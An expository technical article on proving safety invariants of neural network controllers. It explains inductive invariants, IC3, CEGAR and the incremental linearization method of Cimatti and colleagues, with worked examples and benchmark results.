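# Verifying Safety Invariants of Neural Network Controllers by Counterexample-Guided Linear Refinement

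## What must be proved when a neural network controls a system?

A neural network controller is a trained function that takes the state of a physical system, called the plant, at regular intervals and returns an action, such as a steering angle or a drug dose. The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the new state is the input for the next action. The controller's rule is learned rather than written by hand, so people cannot check it by reading it, and testing covers only finitely many runs. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the loop never enters a bad state, whichever permitted state it starts in and however long it runs.

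### Transition systems and invariants

Such a proof needs an exact description of the loop. In *Verification modulo theories*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2023) use a transition system (X, I, T). X is the set of state variables. I is a formula that is true in exactly the initial states. T is a formula over X and a primed copy X' that is true when the primed state is a possible successor of the unprimed one. For a closed loop, T combines the plant's equations with the network's.

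A state is reachable if some finite sequence of steps leads to it from an initial state. An invariant is a property P that is true in every reachable state, and the bad states are those in which P is false. There may be infinitely many reachable states, so listing them is no way to prove P. The usual way is to find an inductive invariant, a formula F that meets two conditions:

- Every initial state satisfies F.
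- Every step from a state that satisfies F ends in a state that satisfies F.

If F also implies P, then P is an invariant. Two checks, each involving at most one step, therefore cover runs of any length.

A true invariant may fail the second condition. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives a small example in which two variables x and y both start at 1, and each step replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + x. The run goes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7) and so on, so y ≥ 1 always holds. But the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies y ≥ 1, while its successor, x = 0, y = 0, does not. The system never reaches the first state, but the second condition covers all states that satisfy the formula, reachable or not, so the induction fails.

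The solution is to prove a stronger formula. The property x ≥ 0 is inductive by itself, and so is the conjunction of x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, which proves the original claim. Here we can prove x ≥ 0 first and then use it to prove the goal. This order does not work if each step instead replaces x by x + y, because then neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive alone, although their conjunction is. Most of the difficulty in proving invariants is in finding the stronger formula, since checking a proposed one is far easier.

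### One pass through the network and unlimited passes

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function, usually to each entry separately. One entry with its activation is a neuron. The most common activation in verification work is ReLU(v) = max(0, v). It has an inactive phase, where the output is 0, and an active phase, where the output equals the input. S-shaped activations are smooth, bounded and non-decreasing, with a single inflection point. Examples are the sigmoid e^v / (1 + e^v), which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1.

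The two families differ in how they can be expressed in logic. Linear real arithmetic is the language of linear equations and inequalities over the reals, joined by "and", "or" and "not". In his lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) translates ReLU networks into it exactly. The equation y = ReLU(v) becomes "either v ≤ 0 and y = 0, or v > 0 and y = v", and the length of the formula for a whole network is polynomial in the network's size. One of his examples has three hidden neurons and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms add up to x₂, so the network returns the larger of its two inputs.

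Sigmoid and tanh contain the exponential function and have no such translation. Bollig shows that, for a set of activations that includes both, deciding formulas about networks is as hard as deciding real arithmetic with exponentials. Tarski asked whether that arithmetic is decidable, and Bollig says the answer is unknown.

Most tools for verifying networks check whether all inputs in a given box produce outputs in a given range after a single pass. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can always decide this, but finding a violating input is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time. Putting the network into a loop makes even one step harder to verify, since the plant's equations may also be nonlinear. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), just enclosing the states that a loop can reach in one step from a given box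 is nontrivial.

A property verified for one pass through the network can sometimes complete the proof of an invariant, though it is not an invariant by itself. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network takes the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit, however many doses follow. The paper reduces this requirement to a property of one decision, that whenever the current concentration c is within the limit, c plus the peak caused by the new dose is also within it. This property is linear in the network's input and output, so the network verifier Marabou can check it. An induction over the number of doses, written in the proof assistant Rocq, then extends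 the result to unlimited time, provided that the gap between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak. The guarantee holds for a simplified model that treats the body as a single compartment.

In that case people found the inductive property by thinking about pharmacology. Other work doesn't need one because it fixes the number of steps in advance. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a time horizon in its definition of a neural feedback system and specifies unsafe states only up to the last step. A common technique for such problems computes a set that encloses all states reachable after each step in turn. Sirman and colleagues object that the errors of these enclosures compound from step to step, which prevents guarantees over unlimited time. This objection is fair against plain forward propagation but has less force against methods that search for an inductive invariant, since each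 of their checks starts afresh from the same formula.

However, invariant checking is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every system. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018) point out in *Invariant Checking of NRA Transition Systems via Incremental Reduction to LRA* that this holds for linear as well as nonlinear real arithmetic. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that it also holds for ReLU controllers, even when the plant only copies the control input into the next state.

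Schilling and Zimmermann's proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs whose numbered lines add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump if it is zero. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a program halts. They build a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs, which stand for the current line number and the two counters. One pass through the network carries out one instruction. The loop reaches a state with the final line number exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide halting. Six hidden layers, integer weights and one initial state are enough for this construction. A single hidden layer also suffices if it is wide enough, so restricting controllers to shallow networks would not make reachability decidable.

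The difficulty comes from running the network repeatedly, since checking a single pass is decidable. Showing that a loop is unsafe is also easier than showing that it is safe. If the loop can reach a bad state, a search through one step, then two, then three and so on will eventually find it, at least when the plant is simple enough (piecewise linear, for instance). But the search never ends if the loop is safe, so proving safety requires something like an inductive invariant.

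### How a program searches for the proof

The basic tool is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers or other data has a solution. Most SMT solvers have two parts. The first treats each inequality as a true-or-false statement and proposes a combination of truth values that makes the whole formula true. The second checks whether any numbers fit that combination. If none do, it returns a small set of conflicting inequalities, and the solver permanently rules out that conflict and resumes the search. To test whether F is inductive, one gives the solver the formula "F holds now, T relates this state to the next, and F fails in the next". If there is no solution, every step preserves F. A solution gives a concrete state where F holds but can fail after one step, like x = −1, y = 1 above.

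When the formulas are too hard to solve or there are too many states to check, verifiers use an abstraction, a simpler system that allows every behavior of the original and possibly more. If the abstraction is safe, so is the original. But an unsafe abstraction doesn't prove the original unsafe, because the extra behavior may include a violation that the original cannot produce, called a spurious counterexample.

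Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses these false alarms to refine the abstraction. It starts with a coarse abstraction and searches it for a violation. If it finds none, the proof is complete. If it finds one, it checks whether the original system can follow the same path. If it can, the violation is real and the procedure stops. Otherwise the path is spurious, so the procedure adds enough detail to the abstraction to exclude it and searches again. The procedure is not guaranteed to terminate.

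Bradley's example illustrates one round of CEGAR. Predicate abstraction records only whether each of a chosen set of conditions is true in a state. Suppose that the only condition is y ≥ 1. The abstraction then has two states, "true" and "false", and it must allow a step from "true" to "false" because the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies the condition and its successor does not. This step is an abstract counterexample of length one. It is spurious because the original system starts at (1, 1) and moves to (2, 2), where y ≥ 1 still holds. Adding the condition x ≥ 0 removes the counterexample, because every step from a state where both conditions are true leads to another such state. The second round therefore finds no violation. Incremental linearization is a form of CEGAR that adds linear lemmas about nonlinear terms instead of conditions like these.

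The search inside each round needs an algorithm of its own, and three of them matter here.

Bounded model checking encodes k steps of the system in one formula. The formula has a separate copy of the variables for each moment and requires the first copy to satisfy I, each consecutive pair to satisfy T, and the last copy to violate P. A solver then searches for a solution, which would be a complete run ending in a bad state. If there is none, the search is repeated with a larger k. The method is good at finding violations, but it generally can't prove safety for unlimited time, because an infinite-state system may keep reaching new states however large k is.

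The same long formulas can yield a proof by k-induction, which shows first that P holds for the first k steps, and then that k consecutive good states, wherever they start, are always followed by another good one. A larger k sometimes proves a property that ordinary induction can't, but not in Bradley's example. For every k, starting at x = −k and y = k(k + 1)/2 gives k good states followed by a bad one. When k = 3, the states are (−3, 6), (−2, 3), (−1, 1) and the bad state (0, 0). Cimatti and colleagues give a nonlinear example with the same problem. In it, x and y start at 2 or more and grow by one at each step, and z is always their product. The property z ≥ x + y is true, but k-induction fails to prove it even for very large k.

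IC3, which Bradley invented, encodes only one step of the system at a time. It keeps a sequence of formulas called frames. The first frame is I, and frame i covers at least all the states reachable within i steps. IC3 uses the solver to check whether some state in the latest frame can reach a bad state in one step. If so, it tries to show that this state is unreachable within that frame's number of steps, working backwards through its predecessors where necessary. If this search reaches an initial state, the system can reach a bad state. Otherwise IC3 derives a fact that excludes the state, generalizes it to exclude many others, and adds it to the frames. It also copies facts that still hold after another step into later frames. When two neighboring frames become equal, that frame is an inductive invariant and the proof is complete.

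The original IC3 works on systems with finitely many states. Applied naively to real numbers, it may exclude one point at a time from an infinite set and never finish. In *Infinite-state Invariant Checking with IC3 and Predicate Abstraction*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues avoid this by running IC3 on the truth values of a set of conditions and adding conditions whenever a counterexample is spurious. On several of their benchmarks, the search added hundreds of conditions.

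### The running example

The running example is a loop with one state variable. The plant is x' = 3x + u, where u is the control input. Without control the state triples at every step, so a start at 0.5 leads to 1.5 and then to 4.5. The controller is a network with two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases:

u = −2.5 ReLU(x) + 2.5 ReLU(−x)

The initial states are those with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the property to prove is that x never leaves this same interval.

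Because the network is so small, one can work out the loop by hand. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so u = −2.5x. If x < 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so u = 2.5 · (−x), which is again −2.5x. In both cases

x' = 3x − 2.5x = 0.5x

Each step halves the distance to zero, so from any x between −1 and 1 the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5, inside the safe set. The safe set contains every initial state and no step leaves it, so it is an inductive invariant and needs no strengthening.

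An SMT solver can reach the same verdict from the exact formula by refuting the two cases separately, since the sign of x fixes the phase of both neurons here. A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. If the network uses tanh instead of ReLU, it has no exact formula in linear arithmetic that the solver could split into cases.

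## How does counterexample-guided linear refinement prove an invariant?

Linear arithmetic can't express a product of two variables exactly, just as it can't express tanh. Incremental linearization replaces the product with an unknown function and searches for a violation. Whenever the violation depends on a wrong value for the product, the method adds a true linear fact about multiplication. Cimatti and colleagues introduced the method for transition systems with polynomial equations. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018) extended it to exponentials and sines and proved it correct in *Incremental Linearization for Satisfiability and Verification Modulo Nonlinear Arithmetic and Transcendental Functions*.

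The method has two levels. The lower level decides whether a single formula containing products has a solution. The upper level searches for an invariant of a transition system and uses the lower level only to check counterexamples.

### An unknown function in place of the product

The procedure first replaces each product xy of two variables with a term fmul(x, y), where fmul is an uninterpreted function. The solver can give such a function any values as long as equal inputs give equal outputs, a rule called congruence. For example, if x = u and y = w, then fmul(x, y) must equal fmul(u, w), but fmul(2, 2) can be 1 or 900. Products with a constant, such as 3x, are already linear and stay unchanged. Longer products need extra variables, so xyw becomes dw with the additional equation d = xy. The procedure also multiplies out brackets and sorts the variables in each term, which keeps the number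 of different fmul terms small.

The new formula allows everything that the old one did, because ordinary multiplication is one of the functions that fmul can be. So if the new formula has no solution, neither has the old one. To exclude the crudest errors, Cimatti and colleagues add three groups of axioms for each term:

- Commutativity: fmul(x, y) = fmul(y, x).
- Sign: fmul(−x, y) and fmul(x, −y) both equal −fmul(x, y), and fmul(−x, −y) equals fmul(x, y).
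- Zero: fmul(x, y) is 0 exactly when x or y is 0. It is positive when x and y have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

The first version of the method added all of these constraints at the start. The 2018 version adds each one only when a candidate solution violates it.

The function symbol may not be worth having, since a new variable for each product would also give an abstraction. Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota (2026) tried this for formulas over the integers in *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*. Plain variables lose congruence, so it has to be added through explicit axioms about pairs of products. Their solver handled 14,011 of 25,444 benchmark formulas without these axioms and only 12,421 with them, because comparing all the pairs took more time than it saved. This suggests that the method relies mostly on the lemmas, though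 congruence may still be useful when it is built into the solver, where it takes much less computation.

### Lemmas that exclude wrong products

A solver for linear arithmetic with uninterpreted functions now looks for a solution. If it finds one, it returns a number for every variable and every fmul term, and the procedure checks the fmul values by multiplying. An example from Cimatti and colleagues has two products, u₁w₁ and u₂w₂. The candidate solution has u₁ = 2, w₁ = 3 and fmul(u₁, w₁) = 7, and u₂ = 3, w₂ = −4 and fmul(u₂, w₂) = 5. The true products are 6 and −12. The zero axiom excludes the 5 because it has the wrong sign, but it can't exclude the 7, which has the right sign.

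For that the method uses the tangent lemma. The graph of xy is a saddle-shaped surface, and the plane that touches it above the point (a, b) is bx + ay − ab. Subtracting the plane from the surface gives

xy − (bx + ay − ab) = (x − a)(y − b)

The right-hand side is zero on the two lines x = a and y = b. These lines divide the (x, y) plane into four regions. In two of them x − a and y − b have the same sign, so the surface lies above the tangent plane, and in the other two it lies below. The tangent lemma at (a, b) states this for fmul:

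- If x = a, then fmul(x, y) = ay. If y = b, then fmul(x, y) = bx.
- If x > a and y > b, or x < a and y < b, then fmul(x, y) > bx + ay − ab.
- If x > a and y < b, or x < a and y > b, then fmul(x, y) < bx + ay − ab.

Here a and b are fixed numbers taken from the candidate solution, so every part of the lemma is linear. For u₁ = 2 and w₁ = 3, the plane is 3x + 2y − 6, and the equalities force fmul(2, 3) to be 6. The same lemma also fixes fmul(2, y) for every y and fmul(x, 3) for every x. Elsewhere it bounds fmul(x, y) on one side only, and that bound differs from the true product by |(x − a)(y − b)|. The difference is 0.01 at (2.1, 3.1) but 4 at (4, 5), where the plane gives 16 and the true product is 20.

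Monotonicity lemmas compare two products. If |x| ≤ |w| and |y| ≤ |z|, then |fmul(x, y)| ≤ |fmul(w, z)|. Splitting into cases by the sign of each number expresses the absolute values in linear arithmetic. The candidate above violates this lemma too, since |2| ≤ |3| and |3| ≤ |−4| but 7 > 5. A monotonicity lemma, unlike a tangent lemma, contains no numbers from the candidate, so it doesn't lose precision when the search moves to other values.

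A single violated lemma is enough to exclude a candidate, but Cimatti and colleagues' implementation adds every lemma the candidate violates. They leave lazier strategies to future work.

A candidate with wrong products may still be close to a true solution, so the procedure searches for one before refining. It keeps the candidate's choice of which inequalities hold, and it makes each product linear by fixing one of the two factors at the candidate's value. Suppose xy = 10, with x and y both between 2 and 4, and the candidate is x = 2, y = 4 with fmul(x, y) = 10. Fixing x = 2 would require y = 5, which is too large, but fixing y = 4 gives x = 2.5, a true solution. The search can miss solutions. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) notes that linear solvers return only rational numbers, so the search always misses irrational solutions, and the procedure would refine forever on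 the formula x · x = 2. This is one reason the procedure is better at ruling solutions out than at finding them.

### Why refinement can loop

Each tangent lemma excludes the candidate that prompted it, but this doesn't ensure progress. For example, the conditions x = y, 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and xy = 5 have no solution, since xy is at most 4, but the abstraction allows x = y = 1 with fmul(1, 1) = 5. The tangent lemma at (1, 1) corrects that value. At every other point with x = y, x − 1 and y − 1 have the same sign, so the lemma gives only a lower bound on the product, which 5 satisfies. The solver can then try x = y = 2, x = y = 1.5 and so on, with the product equal to 5 each time, because each new lemma corrects the product at one point and gives only lower bounds at the others.

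The frontier strategy prevents this kind of loop. For each product of x and y, the procedure keeps a box [lₓ, uₓ] × [l_y, u_y], which starts as the point (0, 0). Whenever x or y lies in its interval, the lemmas added so far must bound the product from both sides. If a new tangent point (a, b) has a > uₓ and b > u_y, the procedure extends the box to include it and adds two further tangent lemmas at (a, l_y) and (lₓ, b), the corners of the new box that combine a new limit with an old one. The rules for the other three directions are symmetric.

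In the example, the candidate at (1, 1) extends the box to [0, 1] for both variables, and the candidate at (2, 2) extends it to [0, 2]. The second extension adds a lemma at (2, 0), where the tangent plane is 2y. By this lemma, fmul(x, y) < 2y whenever x < 2 and y > 0. Every remaining candidate with x = y < 2 therefore has a product below 4, so the product cannot be 5, which completes the refutation.

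The frontier doesn't guarantee termination. If the solver returned 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it, the box would keep growing and the point just outside it would still have no upper bound. This is unlikely in practice, because linear solvers usually return values at the limits of the allowed range, such as x = 2.

The tangent planes at the four corners of a box form the McCormick envelope, the tightest convex region that contains the graph of xy over the box. Over [0, 2] × [0, 2] the envelope is loosest at the center, where it allows any value from 0 to 2 for a product that is actually 1. Dančo and colleagues point out this connection and report that their solver solves 14,086 formulas with the frontier and 14,011 without it. This is a small gain, whereas Cimatti and colleagues call the strategy crucial for performance. The two findings are compatible because the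 solver of Dančo and colleagues works on integers. A loop like the one above can go on forever over the reals, since there are infinitely many between any two, but a bounded range contains only finitely many integers. Their solver also has other upper bounds it can use without the frontier.

The second strategy that Cimatti and colleagues call crucial is lemma rounding. Linear solvers calculate with exact fractions, and a tangent lemma at (a, b) puts the numbers a, b and ab into the formula. If these have long numerators or denominators, every later calculation slows down. But one of the lemma's two equalities is enough to exclude a candidate, so the procedure can round the other coordinate. Suppose the candidate has x = 2.718281, y = 3 and fmul(x, y) = 9. The procedure adds lemmas at (2, 3) and (3, 3) instead of one at (2.718281, 3). Both contain the equality fmul(x, 3) = 3x, which gives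 8.154843 for this x and so excludes the candidate's value of 9.

### Tangents and secants

The same reasoning takes a simple form for functions of one variable. A function is convex on an interval if its second derivative is never negative there. Every tangent to a convex function lies on or below its graph. A secant, the straight line through two points of the graph, lies on or above the graph between those points. For a concave function, whose second derivative is never positive, tangents lie on or above the graph, and secants lie on or below it between their two points.

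For x², the tangent at a is 2ax − a², which is below x² by (x − a)². The secant between l and u is (l + u)x − lu, which is above x² by (x − l)(u − x) between those points. If a candidate counterexample gives a convex function too low a value, the tangent at that point excludes it. If the value is too high, no tangent can exclude it, so the method of Cimatti and colleagues draws two secants from that point on the curve to the nearest points on its left and right where it has drawn secants before.

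A few such lines are often enough. One example in the paper combines x² + y² ≤ 2 with the conditions that x and y are each either at least 1.1 or at most −1.1. For x ≥ 1.1, the tangent at 1.1 gives x² ≥ 2.2x − 1.21 ≥ 1.21. The tangent at −1.1 gives the same bound for x ≤ −1.1, and two more tangents do the same for y. So x² + y² is at least 2.42, which exceeds 2, and no solution exists. The proof replaces the circle with a polygon that encloses it.

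The loop in the previous section is an example of this rule. With x = y the product is x², which is convex, so tangents at points with a = b bound it only from below. The secants come from the lemmas at the mixed corners. When x = y, the plane at (l, u) becomes (l + u)x − lu. Higher powers need their own secants, and Dančo and colleagues add them for x³, x⁴ and so on. With these, the solver took about 20 seconds to find three integers whose cubes add up to 79, while four established solvers failed to do so in three minutes.

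### From one formula to a transition system

Cimatti and colleagues argue against running IC3 on the original system and using the procedure for formulas with products to solve its queries. IC3 makes a very large number of queries and needs each one solved quickly. Many of them have solutions, for instance whenever a state has a predecessor in the current frame. On formulas with solutions the procedure is slow and may not terminate, so one such query could block the whole search. The alternative is an exact solver for polynomial arithmetic, but most of these rely on cylindrical algebraic decomposition, whose running time is doubly exponential in the worst case.

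The other reason is that IC3 for infinite-state systems needs a solver that does more than decide whether a formula has a solution. Some versions need it to eliminate variables from a formula, and others need it to produce an explanation of why a formula has no solution, in a form that yields new conditions. Irfan's (2018) doctoral thesis, which has the same title as the journal paper, attributes the success of IC3 on linear systems to solvers that can do these things. Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic usually can't, or need a very large amount of computation to do so.

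So Cimatti and colleagues replace the products in I, T and P with fmul terms once, at the beginning, and run IC3 on the resulting abstract system. IC3's many queries are then all linear. The products need to be considered again only when IC3 reports a counterexample, which happens far less often than a query.

### Implicit predicate abstraction

The abstract system still has infinitely many states, so the method runs the version of IC3 that uses predicate abstraction. Traditionally, building such an abstraction means choosing a set of conditions, called predicates, and computing in advance which combinations of their truth values can follow which others. Cimatti and colleagues say in their work on IC3 with predicate abstraction that this computation often becomes impractical with a few dozen predicates.

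Implicit abstraction avoids it by changing the query. To find out whether one step can lead from a state that satisfies some formula F to a state outside another formula G, the solver searches for four states instead of two:

- The first state satisfies F.
- The second gives every predicate the same truth value as the first.
- The third is a successor of the second under T.
- The fourth gives every predicate the same truth value as the third, and G is false in it.

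A run of the abstraction is a series of genuine steps, but between steps it can jump to any other state that satisfies the same predicates. The query has a solution exactly when the fully computed abstraction would allow the step, so leaving the abstraction uncomputed does not change the result.

Their example shows where false counterexamples come from. Two integers c and d start at 0, and each step replaces c by c + d and d by d + 1. The property is that d ≤ 3 or c > d. The starting predicates are the conditions that occur in I and P, namely c = 0, d = 0, d ≤ 3 and c ≤ d. The first step leads from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The state (0, 3) gives all four predicates the same truth values as (0, 1), so the abstraction allows a jump from (0, 1) to (0, 3). The next step leads to (3, 4), which violates the property. The real run starts (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2), (3, 3), (6, 4) and never violates the property.

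IC3 detects the error by searching for a real run with the same truth values and finding none. The solver then computes an interpolant for each moment of the path, which is a formula about the state at that moment that follows from the earlier part of the path and contradicts the later part. One interpolant here is d ≤ 2. It follows from the first step, after which d is 1, and contradicts the second, which can reach d > 3 only from d > 2. The inequalities in the interpolants become new predicates, and d ≤ 2 now separates (0, 1) from (0, 3). IC3 keeps all the facts it has derived, because new predicates only remove behavior from the abstraction. Three more refinements complete the proof.

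A proof for a nonlinear system therefore uses two nested refinement loops. The inner loop adds predicates when a counterexample is impossible even if fmul can be any function. The outer loop adds lemmas when a counterexample is possible for some choice of fmul but not for real multiplication.

### Checking a counterexample and refining the system

When the inner loop returns a counterexample with k steps, the method writes out k steps of the system in one formula, as in bounded model checking, and passes it to the procedure for formulas with products. Cimatti and colleagues use only the counterexample's length, so a negative answer rules out every violation with k steps. Requiring the states to match the counterexample as well would make the formula easier, but a negative answer would then rule out only that one path.

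If the formula has a solution, the solution is a real run into a bad state, and the property is false. Otherwise the refutation leaves behind a set of lemmas about the variables at particular moments, for example about x and y after step 3. The abstract system has no moments, only a current state and a next state, so the procedure has to translate each lemma:

- A lemma about the initial moment goes into I.
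- A lemma about a single later moment goes into T twice, once for the current state and once for the next.
- A lemma about two consecutive moments goes into T, with the earlier moment as the current state.

Lemmas that span more than one step don't fit this scheme. The first version of the method treated the earliest moment as the current state and all the others as the next state. The translated lemma is still true but may no longer exclude the counterexample. For example, a monotonicity lemma might compare the products at moments 0 and 2 in a run where x and y are both 2, then 1, then 3. The original lemma applies because 2 ≤ 3, so the product at moment 0 can't exceed the one at moment 2. The translated lemma compares only neighboring moments, and its premise fails between moments 0 and 1 because 2 > 1. It therefore doesn't relate moment 0 to moment 2, and the wrong products can remain.

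In such a case the first implementation stopped, although Cimatti and colleagues never saw this in their experiments. The 2018 version avoids the problem by generating a monotonicity lemma only if both products belong to the same or neighboring moments. Cimatti and colleagues argue that this loses nothing, since a finite number of one-step lemmas can always replace one that spans more steps. For example, tangent lemmas can correct each wrong product separately.

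Many of the violated lemmas are unnecessary for the proof, and each one added slows down all later queries. The procedure therefore writes the steps as a formula again, using the refined abstract system and fixing the states of the counterexample. This formula is linear and has no solution, so the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the formula's parts that contradict each other. The procedure keeps only the lemmas in that core and restarts IC3 on the refined system.

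If IC3 returns "safe", the original system is also safe, because every axiom and lemma is true of real multiplication. When fmul is read as multiplication, every run of the original system satisfies the abstract I and T with all the added lemmas, so the refined system is still an abstraction of the original. The procedure's choice of lemmas, frontiers and rounding affects how long the search takes and whether it ends, but it can't produce a false proof. An "unsafe" result is also reliable, because it comes with a run whose products are correct.

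### The method on a complete example

The nonlinear example from Cimatti and colleagues, where x and y grow together and z = xy, shows how the parts of the method work together. The property to prove is z ≥ x + y. It holds because xy − (x + y) = (x − 1)(y − 1) − 1, which is at least 0 when x and y are both at least 2.

k-induction fails because it considers runs that start anywhere, including at negative numbers. Let both x and y start at 0.5 − k. For k = 3, their common value goes −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, and z goes 6.25, 2.25, 0.25, 0.25. The sum x + y goes −5, −3, −1, 1. The first three states are good and the fourth is bad, since 0.25 < 1. A larger k only makes the run start further back.

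Incremental linearization begins with the abstract system

I: x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2, z = fmul(x, y)

T: x' = x + 1, y' = y + 1, z' = fmul(x', y')

The axioms require only that fmul(2, 2) be positive, so the solver can choose fmul(2, 2) = 1. This makes x = y = 2, z = 1 an initial state that violates the property, since 1 < 4. With real multiplication z would be 4, so the counterexample is spurious. The procedure therefore adds the tangent lemma at (2, 2), where the plane is 2x + 2y − 4.

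Together with x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2, this one lemma implies the property. There are three cases:

- If x = 2, then fmul(x, y) = 2y. This is at least y + 2, which equals x + y, because y ≥ 2.
- If y = 2, the same argument works with x and y exchanged.
- If x > 2 and y > 2, then fmul(x, y) > 2x + 2y − 4. This is greater than x + y, because x + y > 4.

Both I and T need the lemma. Under the translation rules, a lemma from a spurious initial state goes only into I. The abstraction then still allows a wrong product after the first step, such as fmul(3, 3) = 1, until a second counterexample adds a lemma to T. In the run that Cimatti and colleagues print, the refinement adds only the inequality from the third case, and only to T. This is enough for every later state, where x and y are at least 3. But T places no condition on an initial state by itself, so a complete proof also needs the lemma in I, including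 the equalities for x = 2 and y = 2.

IC3 can now finish because the conjunction of x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and z ≥ x + y is inductive in the refined system, and all the checks needed to show this are linear. These three conditions occur in I or P, so they are among the predicates from the start. Their conjunction holds initially by the three cases. Each step adds 1 to x and y, so both stay at 2 or above, and the lemma then gives z' ≥ x' + y' for the next state.

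## On which systems without neural networks does it succeed, and why?

One lemma was enough for the example with z = xy. In 2017 Cimatti and colleagues tested the method on 114 transition systems with polynomial equations, giving each tool an hour of computing time and 6 GB of memory per system. The largest family, HYST, has 65 systems derived from models of continuous physical processes by sampling time at fixed intervals. The SAS13 family comes from C programs, and the nuXmv family from a mailing list for users of nuXmv, the model checker whose IC3 engine the method uses. Cimatti and colleagues wrote another 14 by hand.

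### Results on transition systems

The comparison included three main alternatives. iSAT3 calculates with intervals instead of single numbers, and it reports "maybe unsafe" when it finds a small range of values that might contain a counterexample. The k-induction tool used the SMT solver Z3, which can solve polynomial formulas exactly. The fixed linear abstraction starts with a few facts about each product, such as its sign, and never refines them.

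Each entry below gives the number of systems proved safe, then the number proved unsafe. The totals include 13 systems from three smaller families.

| Tool | All (114) | HYST (65) | Handwritten (14) | SAS13 (13) | HyComp (7) | nuXmv (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental linearization | 60 / 15 | 33 / 7 | 9 / 1 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| iSAT3 | 48 / 2 | 34 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
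| Fixed linear abstraction | 37 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| k-induction with Z3 | 22 / 25 | 12 / 15 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

For nine of the 60 safe systems, no other tool could prove safety. iSAT3 returned "maybe unsafe" 47 times, including for six safe systems. A higher precision setting reduced these results to 19, but iSAT3 didn't solve any more systems.

The fixed abstraction is the most informative comparison because it also runs on nuXmv's IC3 engine, so the main difference is the refinement. It proved 36 of the 60 systems that incremental linearization proved, plus one that incremental linearization did not. Those 36 systems therefore needed little more than the sign of each product, and the proofs of the other 24 depended on refinement.

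The HyComp and nuXmv systems have complicated Boolean logic and large linear parts, and only the two tools that give IC3 a linear problem proved any of them safe. The HYST systems are mostly nonlinear and have little Boolean logic. Incremental linearization proved only one fewer of them safe than iSAT3, even though interval methods should suit these systems better.

Cimatti and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 after building the method into nuXmv. The new version solved 81 of the 114 systems, proving 65 safe and 16 unsafe, while iSAT3 came next with 50. Four of the five additional safety proofs were for handwritten systems, so the improvement on systems from elsewhere was small. iSAT3 still solved five systems that no other tool solved.

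The evaluation also included 126 systems with exponentials and sines, for which no complete method exists. Incremental linearization proved 61 of these safe and 26 unsafe. The fixed abstraction proved 23 safe and k-induction proved 8, all of which incremental linearization also proved safe. iSAT3 can handle such functions only when the variables are bounded. With every variable between −300 and 300, it proved 21 systems safe, while incremental linearization again proved 61.

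The method proved 43 of the 50 systems in one family safe, but it reached no verdict on 29 of the 57 that came from HYST. It also ran out of memory much more often than on polynomial systems. Cimatti and colleagues suspect that the solvers were using brute force and generating useless lemmas.

### Why it is worse at finding violations

Bounded model checking with Z3 found 26 unsafe systems in the 2017 comparison, 11 more than incremental linearization. To report a violation, incremental linearization needs a real run, in which every product has its correct value. The linear solver assigns values without computing the products, and Cimatti and colleagues put the chance of it getting every product right at close to zero.

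Their partial remedy is the search described earlier, which fixes one factor of each product at the candidate's value and solves for the rest. This keeps the problem linear while covering infinitely many possible solutions at once. They found it "surprisingly effective", and the 15 violations are the evidence.

But it can miss even simple rational solutions. Suppose that xy = 6 and x + y = 5, and the candidate is x = 1, y = 4, with the product wrongly set to 6. Fixing either value forces the other, so the search fails. It can find a solution only after the linear solver returns x = 2 or x = 3.

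Exponentials and sines need a different check, because their values are usually irrational. Cimatti and colleagues fix the variables at rational values and test whether the formula holds for every possible function value within proven bounds. For eˣ > 0 at x = 1, the bounds are 65/24 and 325/119, about 2.708 and 2.731, and every number between them is positive. The check can't confirm an equation like eˣ = 2, because the equation can't hold for every value in a range.

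A later paper, *Satisfiability of Non-Linear Transcendental Arithmetic as a Certificate Search Problem* (2023), proves that a solution exists without computing it. For one equation in one variable, its test amounts to looking for a change of sign. For example, x² − 2 is −1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, so it must be zero somewhere in between, although no rational number makes it zero. The test fails on x² = 0, because x² touches zero without changing sign. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* refines with polynomial lemmas instead of linear ones. Its solver can therefore return irrational solutions, but it has to do some of the computationally intensive algebra that incremental linearization avoids.

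The same imbalance appears on single formulas. Cimatti and colleagues ran their SMT solver MathSAT, which uses incremental linearization, on 11,354 formulas of polynomial arithmetic. MathSAT proved that 5,338 have no solution, more than any other solver in the comparison (Z3 proved 5,039). But it found solutions for only 3,514, while Z3 found them for 4,883.

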